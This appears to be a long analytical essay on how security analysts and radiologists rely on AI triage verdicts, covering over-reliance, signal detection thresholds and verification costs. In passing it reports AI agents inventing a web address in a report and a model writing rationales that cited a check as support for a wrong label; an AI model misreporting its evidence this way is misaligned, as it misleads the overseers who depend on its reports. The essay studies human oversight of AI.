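Detection stayed high in the model because the AI also helped catch cancers that radiologists had missed. When a radiologist called an examination normal and the AI rated it highly suspicious, the software displayed a warning and prompted a second look. These warnings led to 204 cancer diagnoses, ten times as many as radiologists found among the tagged examinations. A triage agent that only removed alerts from the queue would have nothing comparable to offset its misses, unless analysts used the time saved to find other attacks.

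The model also counts only cancers found at screening, so it omits any that both the AI and the radiologists missed, and there may be many of these. In *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations*, the 70% of Norwegian examinations that an AI system rated least suspicious contained only 1.8% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, but 34.5% of the interval cancers. Some interval cancers are not visible at screening, so not all of them are AI errors. But anyone who judged the system only by the cancers radiologists had found would think the low-ranked group much safer than it was. A SOC would make the same mistake if it measured its agent's recall against the attacks its own analysts had caught.

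European screening programmes have mostly considered replacing one of the two radiologists. *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*, another Norwegian study, treats this as the largest reduction that current guidelines allow, because it interprets the EU's AI Act as requiring people to oversee AI decisions in healthcare. It adds that the Act's oversight procedures still need to be defined and might one day allow AI alone to read low-risk mammograms. In security operations, Microsoft's agent already closes reported emails on its own.

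## Telling over-reliance from reasonable deference

In Microsoft's trial, analysts who saw a wrong "benign" verdict missed 46% of the malicious emails, while analysts who saw no verdict missed 17%. Reasonable deference could explain some of this apparent over-reliance, because a verdict that is usually correct ought to influence people, and anyone it influences will sometimes follow it when it is wrong.

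In the trial, 50 in every 1,000 emails that the agent labelled benign were malicious. Analysts who had not seen the agent's verdicts would flag about 42 of those 50, but would also wrongly flag about 333 of the 950 harmless emails. So when an analyst thinks an email is malicious and the agent has labelled it benign, an analyst who defers to the agent will be right about 89% of the time.

### Judging deference by its results

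Researchers often define over-reliance in terms of individual decisions. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025), it means switching from a correct first decision to the AI's wrong advice. Measuring this requires recording a decision before the person sees the advice, as most experiments do. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) counts 20 studies that recorded a decision first and four that showed the advice from the start. Microsoft's trial also showed the advice from the start, so nobody can tell which analysts changed their minds.

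Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* that the case-by-case definition leads to contradictions. If people with AI advice do worse than the AI alone, they would do better by following it more, which suggests under-reliance. Yet researchers who apply the case-by-case definition to such results have found that most of the loss comes from accepting wrong advice, which counts as over-reliance.

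Guo and colleagues instead measure how often people side with the AI when it disagrees with their own judgement, and compare this with how often a rational decision-maker with the same information would do so. Someone who sides with the AI more often than that is over-relying. People can also side with it as often as they should but in the wrong cases, and Guo and colleagues measure the resulting loss separately.

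The scoring in Microsoft's trial allows a rough test of this kind. Analysts earned four points for each malicious email they classified correctly and one for each harmless one, so a perfect score was 40. Copying the agent on all 25 emails would have earned 35. Bono's published error rates imply an average of about 33 for analysts who saw the agent's verdicts and 29 for the control group. By the trial's own scoring, the analysts who saw the verdicts could have done better by deferring completely, even though they missed nearly half of the planted malicious emails.

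### Discrimination and threshold

Signal detection theory separates how well people can tell two things apart from how readily they report one of them. When an analyst screens emails, the theory assumes that each email gives some amount of evidence that it is malicious. Malicious emails give more on average, but a clumsy newsletter can look more suspicious than a skilful fake. The analyst flags any email whose evidence exceeds a threshold. Raising the threshold produces fewer false flags and more misses, even if the analyst is just as good at telling the emails apart.

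The measure of discrimination used earlier, *d′*, is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* gives the usual formula:

*d′* = *z*(share of malicious emails flagged) − *z*(share of harmless emails flagged)

Here *z* converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The threshold is minus the average of the same two *z* values. The threshold is zero when someone misses malicious emails at the same rate as they wrongly flag harmless ones, and positive when they are reluctant to flag.

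Applied to the emails that the agent called benign, the formulas give these results. The calculation is not Bono's.

| Measure | Control group | Analysts who saw the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious emails caught | 83% | 54% |
| Harmless emails wrongly flagged | 35% | 14% |
| Discrimination (*d′*) | 1.34 | 1.18 |
| Threshold | −0.28 | 0.49 |

Discrimination barely fell, but the threshold rose by about 0.77. The higher threshold alone would have cut the catch rate from 83% to 57%, so it accounts for most of the drop.

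Some rise in the analysts' threshold was justified, because people should demand more evidence for something rarer. According to *Affective Bias Through the Lens of Signal Detection Theory*, the ideal threshold is ln(β) divided by *d′*, where β is the odds that an email is harmless, multiplied by the penalty for a needless flag and divided by the penalty for a miss. Malicious emails made up 20% of the whole queue, so the odds that an email was harmless were 4 to 1. Among emails the agent called benign, only 5% were malicious, so the odds were 19 to 1. The penalties are the same for both groups of emails and cancel out, so the justified rise is ln(19/4) divided by a *d′* of about 1.26, or roughly 1.2. The analysts raised their threshold by about two-thirds of that.

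This calculation treats each group as one analyst and assumes that the evidence from both kinds of email follows bell curves of equal width. It also assumes that the control group expected a fifth of the emails to be malicious. If they expected a share closer to the 12% in Microsoft's random sample, the justified rise would be about 0.75, almost exactly the observed rise.

The trial was also small for this purpose, with one planted miss per analyst, so the true rise could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3 to 1.2, and a substantial loss of discrimination is also possible. Part of the rise may have come from the queue order, since the emails marked benign came last. Still, the trial gives no sign that "benign" verdicts moved the analysts' threshold too far.

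The "malicious" verdicts were 80% correct, which would justify lowering the threshold by about 2.7, but analysts lowered it by only 0.2. Bono presents the analysts' independence as reassuring, but it also means that they made little use of good information.

In *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, Douer and Meyer found the same mistake in a laboratory. They asked 60 students to pick out defective items, shown as rectangles that tended to be longer than normal ones. A red or green light showed an automated system's verdict. The researchers tested four combinations of more and less accurate people and systems. In three of them, students responded to the light by adjusting their threshold for calling an item defective, but by less than they should have. They adjusted it correctly in the fourth.

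The largest gap was among students who found the rectangles hard to judge but had an accurate system. Their thresholds for red and green lights should ideally have differed by 3.9, but they differed by 2.0. With the system's help these students reached a *d′* of 2.0, while the system alone reached 2.3, so they would have done better to ignore the rectangles and follow the light. They learned after every decision whether they had been right, which SOC analysts rarely do.

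### How the cost of a miss changes the answer

The losses from false alarms and misses cancel out when comparing two thresholds, but they determine where each threshold should be. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (Chowdhury and Tanvir, 2026) turns the earlier rule for when an alarm is worth answering into a minimum probability of attack, equal to the loss from a false alarm divided by the combined loss from a false alarm and a miss. Chowdhury and Tanvir tested this only in simulations, without analysts, but the formula also applies to people's decisions.

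The trial's scoring treats a miss as four times as bad as a needless flag, so the rule is to flag any email with at least a 20% chance of being malicious. If a miss is ten times as bad, as Chowdhury and Tanvir assume, that threshold falls to 9%. When an unaided analyst would flag an email but the agent classifies it as benign, the email has about an 11% chance of being malicious. The analyst should therefore usually accept the agent's verdict under the trial's scoring, but reject it under Chowdhury and Tanvir's assumption.

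The next table gives the ideal results for analysts with a *d′* of 1.18 when 5% of the emails they review are malicious.

| A miss is this many times as bad as a needless flag | Malicious emails caught | Harmless emails flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 23% | 3% |
| 11 | 55% | 15% |
| 20 | 74% | 29% |
| 50 | 92% | 59% |

The analysts in the trial caught 54% and wrongly flagged 14%, which is close to ideal if a miss is eleven times as bad as a false alarm. They may have weighed misses that heavily because, in their jobs, a successful phishing email does more harm than losing four points. But the same behaviour would be serious over-reliance in an organisation where a miss is fifty times as bad. A SOC therefore can't judge whether its analysts defer too much until it has decided, at least roughly, how much worse a missed attack is than a wasted investigation.

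### What human review adds to recall

The previous section compared full review with a resolve-benign policy for an agent that catches 80% of malicious emails. The table adds a SOC that acts on anything that either the agent or an analyst flags:

| Arrangement | Malicious emails caught |
|---|---|
| Analysts alone | 82% |
| Analysts review everything with the agent's verdicts | 81% |
| Resolve-benign policy | 70% |
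| SOC acts on anything that the agent or an analyst flags | 91% |

The figure for analysts alone comes from the error rates by verdict, and is slightly higher than the 79% average given earlier.

Giving analysts the verdicts does not improve recall here, though it reduces false flags. Splitting the misses by what the agent did, as Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003) do in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, shows why. The agent misses 20% of malicious emails, and analysts miss 46% of those, or 9.2% of the total. The agent catches the other 80%, but analysts wrongly clear 12% of those, or another 9.6% of the total. The agent had therefore flagged about half of the malicious emails that get through. Even a perfect agent would leave 12% undetected if analysts kept overruling it at that rate.

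Aljumaily, Abed and Alseelawi (2026), in *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense*, found the same effect in a simulation. When analysts reviewed all flagged alerts instead of 12%, the false-alarm rate fell from 12.6% to 0.7%, but detection also fell from 97% to 89%. The drop in detection follows from their assumptions that analysts wrongly reject a tenth of real attacks and that automated responses to unreviewed alerts always work.

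### When people and agents miss the same attacks

If a SOC acts on everything that either the agent or an analyst flags, an attack escapes only when both miss it:

share of attacks that both miss = agent's miss rate × analysts' miss rate on the attacks that the agent misses

In the trial, this is 20% × 46%, or 9.2%. Using the control group's overall miss rate of about 18% instead of 46% would give 3.6%. That would be correct only if the attacks the agent missed were no harder to detect than others and its verdicts did not influence anyone. Strigini and colleagues warn against assuming this kind of independence.

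The control group caught 83% of Bono's planted misses and 82% of the other malicious emails, so the planted misses were no harder to catch. Real misses may well be harder, which is the main objection to applying the trial's figures to them.

Alberdi and colleagues used the software's real misses in their mammography study. Readers without the software caught 90% of the cancers it had marked correctly, 66% of those where it had marked only the wrong area, and 46% of those on images it had left unmarked. The cancers on unmarked images were evidently harder for people too, but readers who used the software caught only 21% of them.

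The signal detection results are less reassuring here than in the phishing trial. On unmarked images, readers with the software had a *d′* of about 0.75, compared with 1.07 for readers without it, so they may have become worse at recognising cancer as well as more reluctant to report it. However, the two groups contained different people, and experienced readers later judged that six of the 30 cancers were probably invisible. The threshold for reporting cancer was 0.54 higher with the software, less than the increase of about 0.76 that the mix of cases would justify. Alberdi and colleagues say that treating a missing mark as evidence of health could be rational.

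In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026), radiologists checked mammograms that either an AI system or another radiologist had already read. These second readers missed 32 of the 52 cancers that the first reader had missed (62%), but only 13 of the 316 that the first reader had found (4%). They could see the first reader's marks, so the gap reflects both deference and the fact that some cancers are harder for both readers to detect.

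AI also misses many of the cancers that radiologists miss. It located 3 of 18 in *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* and 16 of 46 in *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, though some of these cancers were not visible at screening.

Language models also make some of the same mistakes as people. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items, including unsafe actions by AI agents and attempts at deception. Majority decisions by groups of three were right on 62.5% of all items, but on only 36.7% of the items that Anthropic's Sonnet model got wrong. People and the model were both wrong on 22% of items, compared with the 13% expected if their errors were independent.

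When raters saw several candidate answers from Sonnet, their accuracy on the items Sonnet got wrong fell to 20.6%, while their overall accuracy hardly changed. For one set of AI agents' plans, they recognised fewer of the unsafe plans (81.2% instead of 89.7%) and more of the safe ones, as would happen with a higher threshold for calling a plan unsafe. Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons don't show that the assistance caused the changes.

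The overlap varies by task. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found almost none in Hidden Agenda, a threat-detection dataset. The threats in it that people missed and the AI caught were all technical, such as disguised links. *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers* looked only at cancers on which AI and people disagreed. The median size was 9 mm for the cancers that AI missed and 21 mm for those that people missed. A SOC would have to measure the overlap for its own alerts.

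The correlation between human and model errors may be hard to reduce. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) reports that instructing language models to reason differently from people did not reliably make the models' errors differ from people's. Adding a second AI model may help less than adding a person, since Shi and colleagues found that errors had a correlation of 0.60 between two models and 0.41 between people and models.

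Agreement between an analyst and an AI agent is also weaker evidence when both tend to miss the same threats. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) analyses people who treat an AI's evidence as independent of their own and so count the same evidence twice. Suppose 5% of the emails an agent dismisses are malicious, and an analyst reads one and finds nothing wrong. If analysts miss 17% of the malicious emails in this group, the chance that this one is malicious falls to 1.4%. If they miss half, because the emails the agent misses are hard for everyone, it falls only to 3.9%.

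### The price of reviewing dismissed alerts

At the trial's rates, analysts reviewing 1,000 dismissed emails that include 50 agent misses would spend about 30 hours, catch about 27 of the 50 and wrongly flag about 133 harmless emails. If a miss is four times as bad as a needless flag, the 27 catches would make up for only 108 of the 133 needless flags, even before counting the reading time. Ignoring that time, the review breaks even when a miss is about five times as bad as a needless flag.

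The next table adds the cost of the time analysts spend resolving needless flags, which the previous section's estimates left out. It assumes 15 minutes per flag and $60 per analyst hour, both illustrative figures. The 54% catch rate comes from the phishing trial, and the 21% is the rate at which readers in Alberdi and colleagues' study caught cancers that the software had not marked.

| Attacks among dismissed alerts | Hours per attack found, at 54% caught | Cost per attack found | Hours per attack found, at 21% caught | Cost per attack found |
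|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 2.3 | $140 | 6 | $360 |
| 1 in 212 | 25 | $1,500 | 65 | $3,900 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,200 | $72,000 | 3,100 | $186,000 |

Whether any of these prices is worth paying depends on how much harm a missed attack would cause. If one missed phishing email in 1,000 led to a breach costing $1 million, catching a phishing email would save $1,000 on average. Full review would then be worth its cost when one dismissal in 20 is an attack, even at the lower catch rate, but not when one in 212 is. If the breach cost $10 million, full review would be worth its cost at one in 212 as well.

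These prices are probably too low for most other alerts, which take far longer to check than a reported email. But a missed takeover of an administrator's account could do much more damage than a typical phishing email. A SOC could reasonably let the agent close reported newsletters without human review and still have a person check every alert it dismisses that involves an administrator.

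## Alerts the agent escalates and the reports it writes

Unlike a bedside alarm, an alert that an AI triage agent escalates comes with a written report. The report can save the analyst most of the investigation, unless the analyst must repeat the investigation to check the report.

### What it costs to check a report

Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, reviewed 40 studies, six of them in health care, and found automation bias even when people had only one task. Researchers had long believed it occurred only when people were juggling several. The single tasks typically involved diagnosis rather than monitoring, and the automation's output was complicated to check. This suggests that people defer more when checking is harder. However, few of the studies reported whether the bias was statistically significant against a control condition, and the tasks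 also differed in other ways.

An analyst can check the agent's triage report in three ways. Suppose the agent reports that the São Paulo sign-in came through a privacy service and that the account did nothing unusual afterwards. Reading the report critically takes a minute or two and might expose a contradiction. Opening the log entries it cites takes longer, but would expose an entry that the agent had invented or misread. Neither would reveal evidence that the agent never collected, such as a new rule forwarding the employee's email to an outside address. To find that, the analyst has to search independently, which can take almost as long as investigating the alert from scratch.

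A check is worth doing if:

chance that the report is wrong × chance that the check reveals the error × loss avoided > verification cost

A quick check doesn't necessarily find more errors per hour than a slow one. Suppose one report in ten is wrong. If reading a report takes two minutes and exposes a tenth of the errors, an analyst finds one error for every 200 minutes of reading. If a ten-minute investigation exposes half of the errors, the analyst also finds one every 200 minutes, but misses only half of the errors in the reports checked instead of nine-tenths.

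People do seem to limit how much they check. *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* (2019) analyses how often students in Lyell and colleagues' prescribing experiment used the built-in drug reference. When they opened it, they spent 34% of their time reading it if they had no warning software, 18% if the software was correct and 27% if it was wrong. Judging by the published averages, they also read for roughly a minute whether a case listed three medicines or eight.

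Students who looked up the relevant medicine made fewer errors, although careful students may look up more medicines and make fewer errors anyway. But when students opened the entry for a medicine that the software had wrongly warned against, 45.9% still withheld it, even though the entry contradicted the warning.

### A field study in a university SOC

In *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026) followed analysts who used an agent's reports in their daily work. Two doctoral students from the University of South Florida spent 14 months as Tier 1 analysts in the SOC of a large university, where most of the analysts were students. They built an agent to fit how their colleagues worked, tried it on their own tickets (the records of individual alerts), and offered it to experienced colleagues for the last four months.

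An analyst started the agent by giving it a ticket number or pasting in an alert. The agent looked up outside addresses in threat-intelligence services, searched the SIEM for the computer involved, and used the university's network records to identify the device and its owner. It then drafted a report in the SOC's usual format. It could read these systems but not change them, and an analyst closed every ticket. For most of the period it ran on GLM-4.7-Flash, a language model small enough to run on one machine inside the SOC, so a stronger model might make different mistakes.

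Six analysts used the agent on the 108 tickets that the researchers coded, and three of them handled 100 of the tickets. The researchers compared each of the agent's drafts with the report the analyst filed, using a similarity score that ignores word order. The median score was 96.7%, compared with 51% for reports that analysts wrote from scratch. Two reports written separately about the same alert would score well above zero because they would mention the same addresses and computers.

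Analysts tended to keep either nearly all of a draft's text or none of it, but they were more selective about its verdict and recommendation. They kept at least some of the text on 98 tickets (91%), the verdict on 72 (67%) and the recommendation on 74 (69%). On 20 tickets they pasted in almost the entire draft and changed only the recommendation.

They rarely discussed a case with the agent, and on 91 of 108 tickets they sent it nothing after the opening request. On the other 17, most of their further messages questioned or redirected it. For example, they asked for raw evidence on six tickets and said it had skipped a step on four. They discarded the draft text on 24% of these 17 tickets, compared with 7% of the other 91.

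### Why analysts removed actions but never added any

The analysts struck out the agent's recommended action on 34 tickets. The researchers found no case in which an analyst added an action the agent had not proposed. Most changes to the verdict went in the same direction, as this breakdown of the published totals shows.

| Agent's verdict | Analyst closed as benign | Analyst closed as uncertain | Analyst closed as malicious | Recommended action struck out |
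|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign (38 tickets) | 38 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Uncertain (40) | 26 | 12 | 2 | 24 |
| Malicious (30) | 7 | 1 | 22 | 10 |

Analysts made the verdict less serious on 34 tickets and more serious on two. They accepted every benign verdict.

Local knowledge explains many of these changes. Of the 26 uncertain alerts that analysts closed as benign, 15 came from the same rule, which fires when a computer contacts a Cloudflare tunnel. These tunnels let outsiders reach a machine on a private network. Attackers use them, but so do students running their own devices, and the analysts knew this was common on their network. The agent couldn't look this up. In four of the seven cases where analysts changed "malicious" to "benign", the firewall had already blocked the traffic. On two other tickets, analysts deleted an action because someone had already taken it.

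Local knowledge can also make an alert more worrying. An analyst might know that the owner of an active account left the university last year. But most alerts are benign, so facts like that should change far fewer verdicts, and 38 tickets may not have included such a case.

The analysts may also have learned to discount the agent's recommendations, as people do with alarms that rarely matter. An analyst who has seen the agent recommend action on a dozen student tunnels has good reason to delete the next such recommendation, even though that tunnel might belong to an attacker. The analysts did not dismiss everything, since they kept 20 of the 30 recommendations that came with a "malicious" verdict. If they were discounting recommendations, they should have struck out more as they saw more of the same alert, including some that an independent investigator would have thought necessary.

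The third possibility is that analysts relied too much on benign verdicts. Automation bias would lead them to accept all 38, but so would good judgement if all 38 were right. In Microsoft's trial, analysts who saw the agent's verdicts overruled 14% of its correct "benign" ones. At that rate, the South Florida analysts would have overruled about five. They may have deferred more than the analysts in Microsoft's trial, but the difference could also be because they knew their own network, had no short time limit, and chose which alerts to give the agent.

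There may also have been no errors to catch. Even if one benign verdict in 20 were wrong, a set of 38 would contain none about one time in seven.

All three explanations could be true at once. The study can't separate them, because nobody independently established what had happened in each case. Banstola and colleagues acknowledge that the agent's reasoning had influenced the analysts, so they could not judge its accuracy independently. They suggest hiring other analysts to redo some of the tickets. The 38 benign ones would be the most useful to redo, without showing the new analysts the agent's reports.

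### Whether the analysts stayed vigilant

Banstola and colleagues say their observations "seem to alleviate" the concern that analysts will trust AI too much and stop checking it. They have some good evidence for this. Analysts added at least one screenshot of their own to 51 tickets, so they must often have consulted a source themselves. On 12 tickets they supplied details about a device, user or network traffic that the agent hadn't found.

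An analyst also caught a serious error in one report, where the agent had named a suspicious web address that appeared neither in the alert nor in any lookup. The address looked like the other evidence in the draft, and the analyst discovered the problem by asking where it had come from. This was the only invented detail the researchers found, although they had the agent's full records and could have spotted others.

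In another case, an alert included a background link to a page about a known piece of malware. The agent wrote as though it had found that malware on the university's computer. The analyst closed the ticket as benign, and the researchers agreed that the agent was clearly wrong.

These examples show that analysts checked some claims that something was wrong, but they are much weaker evidence about whether anyone would notice an attack the agent missed. A "malicious" verdict creates work, so an analyst who doubts it has a reason to look closer, whereas a "benign" verdict lets the analyst close the ticket. The analysts in Microsoft's trial also resisted "malicious" verdicts more than "benign" ones. The researchers could compare a report with what the agent had looked up, but that comparison would not reveal an attack that none of the lookups covered.

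The timings suggest that long independent searches were uncommon. The fastest of the three main users took a median of 7.6 minutes to close a ticket after loading it, including the agent's run time, and estimated that a usual ticket took about 15 minutes by hand. Routine alerts may not need a longer review, and one analyst said that saving time on "boring procedural tasks" left more for analysis.

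The study's conditions also favoured caution. Managers gave access only to analysts they considered experienced, to reduce the chance that someone would overlook an error. The researchers told the analysts to treat the output as decision support, and the SOC had not officially approved the tool, so they used it at their own risk. New analysts working with an approved product might check the output less.

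### What the screenshots proved

The agent's first version reported its lookup results as text. The text was accurate, but analysts wouldn't rely on it, and one insisted on repeating the queries by hand. Analysts used the agent on only three tickets in the first four weeks. On 28 May the researchers changed the agent to attach a screenshot of each page it consulted. Use then grew, and over the last four weeks of the usage record analysts ran 47.9% of the SOC's tickets through the agent.

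Banstola and colleagues conclude that verifiability is the key to adoption. Screenshots do make one kind of check quick. An analyst could see that the agent had not made up the result, because the software captured each image directly from the source and the language model could produce only text.

A screenshot can't show that the agent looked in the right place or drew the right conclusion. The agent labelled seven tickets "malicious" that the analyst labelled "benign". Five of them depended on how much weight to give an address's clean reputation when a rule detects malicious traffic from it, which a screenshot of the reputation page can't settle.

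The screenshots also saved clerical work, because analysts always put screenshots in their reports and could now paste in the agent's. They kept at least some of its images on 95 of the 105 later tickets, but that doesn't show how carefully they examined the images.

Convenience mattered in other ways. Analysts could rewrite the agent's standing instructions, including the layout of its reports. Median reuse was 98.2% on tickets where they had rewritten the instructions and 69.8% under the original ones. A report in an analyst's preferred layout is easier to paste, whether or not it is easier to check. Only three tickets came before the screenshots, and the analysts gained experience throughout, so the study can't show how much of the rise in use came from verifiability.

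Hahn, Mamoon and colleagues (2026) describe a similar case at a multinational company's SOC in *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations*. Two researchers spent six months there building language-model tools with the analysts, who moved from scepticism to sustained use. In both SOCs, the developers worked beside the analysts who used their tools, an arrangement few vendors can offer.

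### When the model explains but doesn't investigate

Analysts treat a language model differently when it has no access to their systems. In *LLMs in the SOC*, Singh, Tariq and colleagues (2025) examined 3,090 queries that 45 analysts at the security company eSentire sent to GPT-4 between May 2023 and March 2024. The analysts used the model through a web page and could not give it confidential data. The model had no connection to the internet or the company's internal security systems.

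Ndichu and colleagues report that the most common use was understanding, analysing or writing commands, which made up 31% of queries. Another 22% involved writing and editing text, and 41% of interactions were one-off conversations. An analyst might paste in an unfamiliar command from an alert, ask what it does, and go back to the investigation.

Singh and colleagues conclude that analysts use language models to make sense of evidence and keep important decisions for themselves. CSIRO, the Australian research agency whose scientists led the study, says the analysts preferred evidence and context that would support their own decisions. That may be true, but they had little reason to ask the model whether an alert was an attack, because it had no access to the logs it needed to decide. In South Florida, where the agent could search the logs, analysts kept two-thirds of its verdicts.

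The queries also don't show what analysts did with the answers. If GPT-4 wrongly described a malicious command as a routine software update, an analyst could close the alert on that basis without asking for a verdict. The researchers studied the analysts' behaviour and did not evaluate the model's performance, so they can't say how often this happened.

Practitioners say they want the same division of labour. Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, interviewed 25 SOC practitioners who had used language models, from 17 organisations. Most valued the models for repetitive work such as reporting, but a majority rejected them for detecting attacks and analysing incidents. They worried that as they delegated more, over-reliance would lead to missed attacks. Practitioners who hold this view can still accept a well-written report at the end of a shift.

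### When an explanation exposes an error

An explanation helps people detect an error if it leads them to a fact they can check without redoing the whole task. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research in which explanations reduced over-reliance when checking the AI's output was easy compared with solving the problem alone, and other research in which they increased it. In *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, Romeo and Conti (2025) reviewed 35 studies and found that explanations can make a system more acceptable to people but often don't improve their decisions or reduce automation bias.

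Language models can misdescribe their evidence when they explain a decision. In *When AI Investigators Cannot Trust Their Tools* (2026), researchers deliberately corrupted some of the evidence about network traffic before a model classified it. The model adopted the corrupted label in 307 of the cases passed to it. In all 307, one of the checks available to the model pointed to the correct label, yet 88% of its written rationales cited that check as support for the wrong label. Citing the check would have made the rationale more convincing to anyone who didn't open the check's result, which would have shown them the mistake.

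Model explanations are more accurate when the verdict is right, which is when analysts least need them to reveal a problem. *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (2026) rates explanations of attacks that models had correctly identified, with average scores of 3.79 to 4.64 out of 5 across tasks. Those scores don't cover explanations of false positives or false negatives.

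The largest experiment on explanation formats covered here comes from radiology. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 cases from a short description and scans. One group worked without AI. The others received GPT-4's advice as a short answer with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses with brief justifications, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The researchers left GPT-4's mistakes in the advice.

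| Format of advice | GPT-4's accuracy | Radiologists' accuracy compared with no AI | Followed correct diagnoses | Followed wrong diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 75% | +5.0 points | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Ranked list (first choice) | 65% | +2.5 points | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | +12.2 points | 91–94% | 30% |

The ranges in the table depend on whether the accompanying explanation was correct. Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant.

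Spitzer and colleagues' claim that reasoning helped radiologists recognise and correct GPT-4's errors holds in comparison with the ranked list, but not with the short answer. Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with the reasoning as with the short answer. The reasoning group did better than the short-answer group partly because GPT-4 was right on one more case in that format, and partly because the radiologists followed correct diagnoses slightly more often. The reasoning seems to have made correct diagnoses more persuasive without helping radiologists reject wrong ones.

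The advantage over the short answer remained after the researchers adjusted for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct, but it was not significant among only the cases where all three formats were right or all three were wrong. The wrong diagnoses also came from partly different cases in each format, so the rates of following them are not directly comparable.

Faulty reasoning seemed to have little effect on whether radiologists followed a correct diagnosis. When GPT-4 gave the right diagnosis for the wrong reasons, radiologists in the reasoning group followed it 94% of the time, compared with 91% when its reasons were sound. They may have recognised the diagnosis from the scan and paid little attention to the reasoning.

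Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a ranked list of five options looked complete to radiologists and discouraged them from thinking of others. A ranked list in an agent's report could have the same effect in a SOC. For example, the report might list a privacy service as the probable cause of a sign-in, with travel and a location error as possible causes. An analyst could then choose among these three harmless explanations without considering a stolen password.

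In *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, Rajhans (2025) compared four styles of explanation for AI recommendations on security alerts. Twelve security analysts and twelve graduate students each judged 16 simulated alerts, four in each style. The first style showed how confident the AI was, and the second gave its reasoning in two or three sentences. The third described what would have changed the recommendation, for example that the alert would have had a lower priority if the address were not on a list of known threats. The fourth showed the AI's confidence first and let participants open the reasoning.

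| Explanation style | Correct decisions | Average time per alert | Workload score (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 65% | 18.4 sec | 37.5 |
| Written reasoning | 71% | 16.7 sec | 42.1 |
| What would change the recommendation | 78% | 21.2 sec | 58.3 |
| Confidence with optional reasoning | 82% | 19.1 sec | 49.6 |

Participants read the written reasoning fastest, and novices sometimes accepted it uncritically. They did better when told what would change the recommendation, perhaps because that identifies the fact it depends on. For example, an analyst who knows that a recommendation depends on an address being on a threat list can check the list. Explanations of this kind also took the most effort, which could discourage people from using them when the queue is long.

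The experiment can't show that any of these explanations is better than none, because participants always had one. The results also combine alerts the AI got right with any it got wrong, so a style could score well just because it made people more likely to accept correct advice. Rajhans reports higher "trust calibration" for the two most accurate styles, but the scale measures how much people trust the system, not whether they trust it at the right times.

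A confident tone can persuade people without giving them anything to check. In *Bridging Expertise Gaps*, Tariq, Singh and colleagues (2025) had 58 non-experts look for phishing emails or network intrusions, with and without a language model to consult. Participants accepted definite-sounding suggestions more readily, whether or not the suggestions were right. The model still improved their results overall, though each person judged only two or three items with its help. Sánchez found no clinical study that directly tested whether fluent, assured language increases automation bias.

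One alternative is to give people evidence without a verdict. *ContextBuddy* (Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2025) tested an assistant that selects relevant information about an alert and shows the evidence for and against each type of intrusion. Thirteen non-experts were 21.1% more accurate and took 24% less time with it than when they worked unaided. Because the comparison was with unaided work, the gain may have come from the selected information rather than from leaving out a verdict.

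## Hidden misses, changing trust and attackers who adapt

Most of the experiments described so far lasted an hour or two, so participants' trust had little time to change. A SOC analyst may work with the same agent for years, and their trust in it will depend on which of its mistakes they learn about.

### Which errors an analyst discovers

An analyst who investigates a harmless alert that the agent escalated usually finds the mistake the same day, but learns of a real attack that the agent dismissed only if something else exposes the intruder. In the example queue used throughout, the agent escalates 1,355 alerts, 500 of them harmless, and dismisses 45 attacks. An analyst who works through the escalations could find nearly all 500 mistakes. If a tenth of the missed attacks come to light and somebody traces them to the agent, the analyst will hear about four or five.

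To that analyst, the agent's escalations look unreliable and its dismissals look almost perfect. One in 212 dismissed alerts is an attack, but the analyst's experience suggests about one in 2,100. Occasional checks correct this impression slowly, because a small sample of dismissals will usually contain no attack. This uneven feedback would encourage both alert fatigue towards escalations and automation bias towards dismissals, even in an analyst who weighed the available evidence well. This may be one reason the South Florida analysts struck out 34 of their agent's recommended actions but overruled none of its benign verdicts.

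Nurses get better feedback on missed alarms than SOC analysts do, because a patient who deteriorates after one often shows it within minutes or hours, in front of the staff who missed it. Feedback is slower in other parts of medicine. In the NHS chest X-ray trial, patients whose cancers both the AI and the human readers had missed typically waited almost six months for a diagnosis. But a radiologist can return to the old X-ray and see whether the cancer was visible, and screening researchers count the cancers that doctors find between screenings. A SOC has no comparable count of its misses, and analysts with a full queue have little reason to reopen a closed alert and correct its label.

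### How long intruders go undetected

Two companies that investigate break-ins publish figures on how long intruders go undetected. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) covers the intrusions that Google's security firm Mandiant investigated in 2025. *Nowhere, man* (Sophos, 2026) covers 661 cases that Sophos handled in the year to October 2025.

| Cases | Median time undetected |
|---|---|
| Mandiant, all | 14 days |
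| Mandiant, espionage | 122 days |
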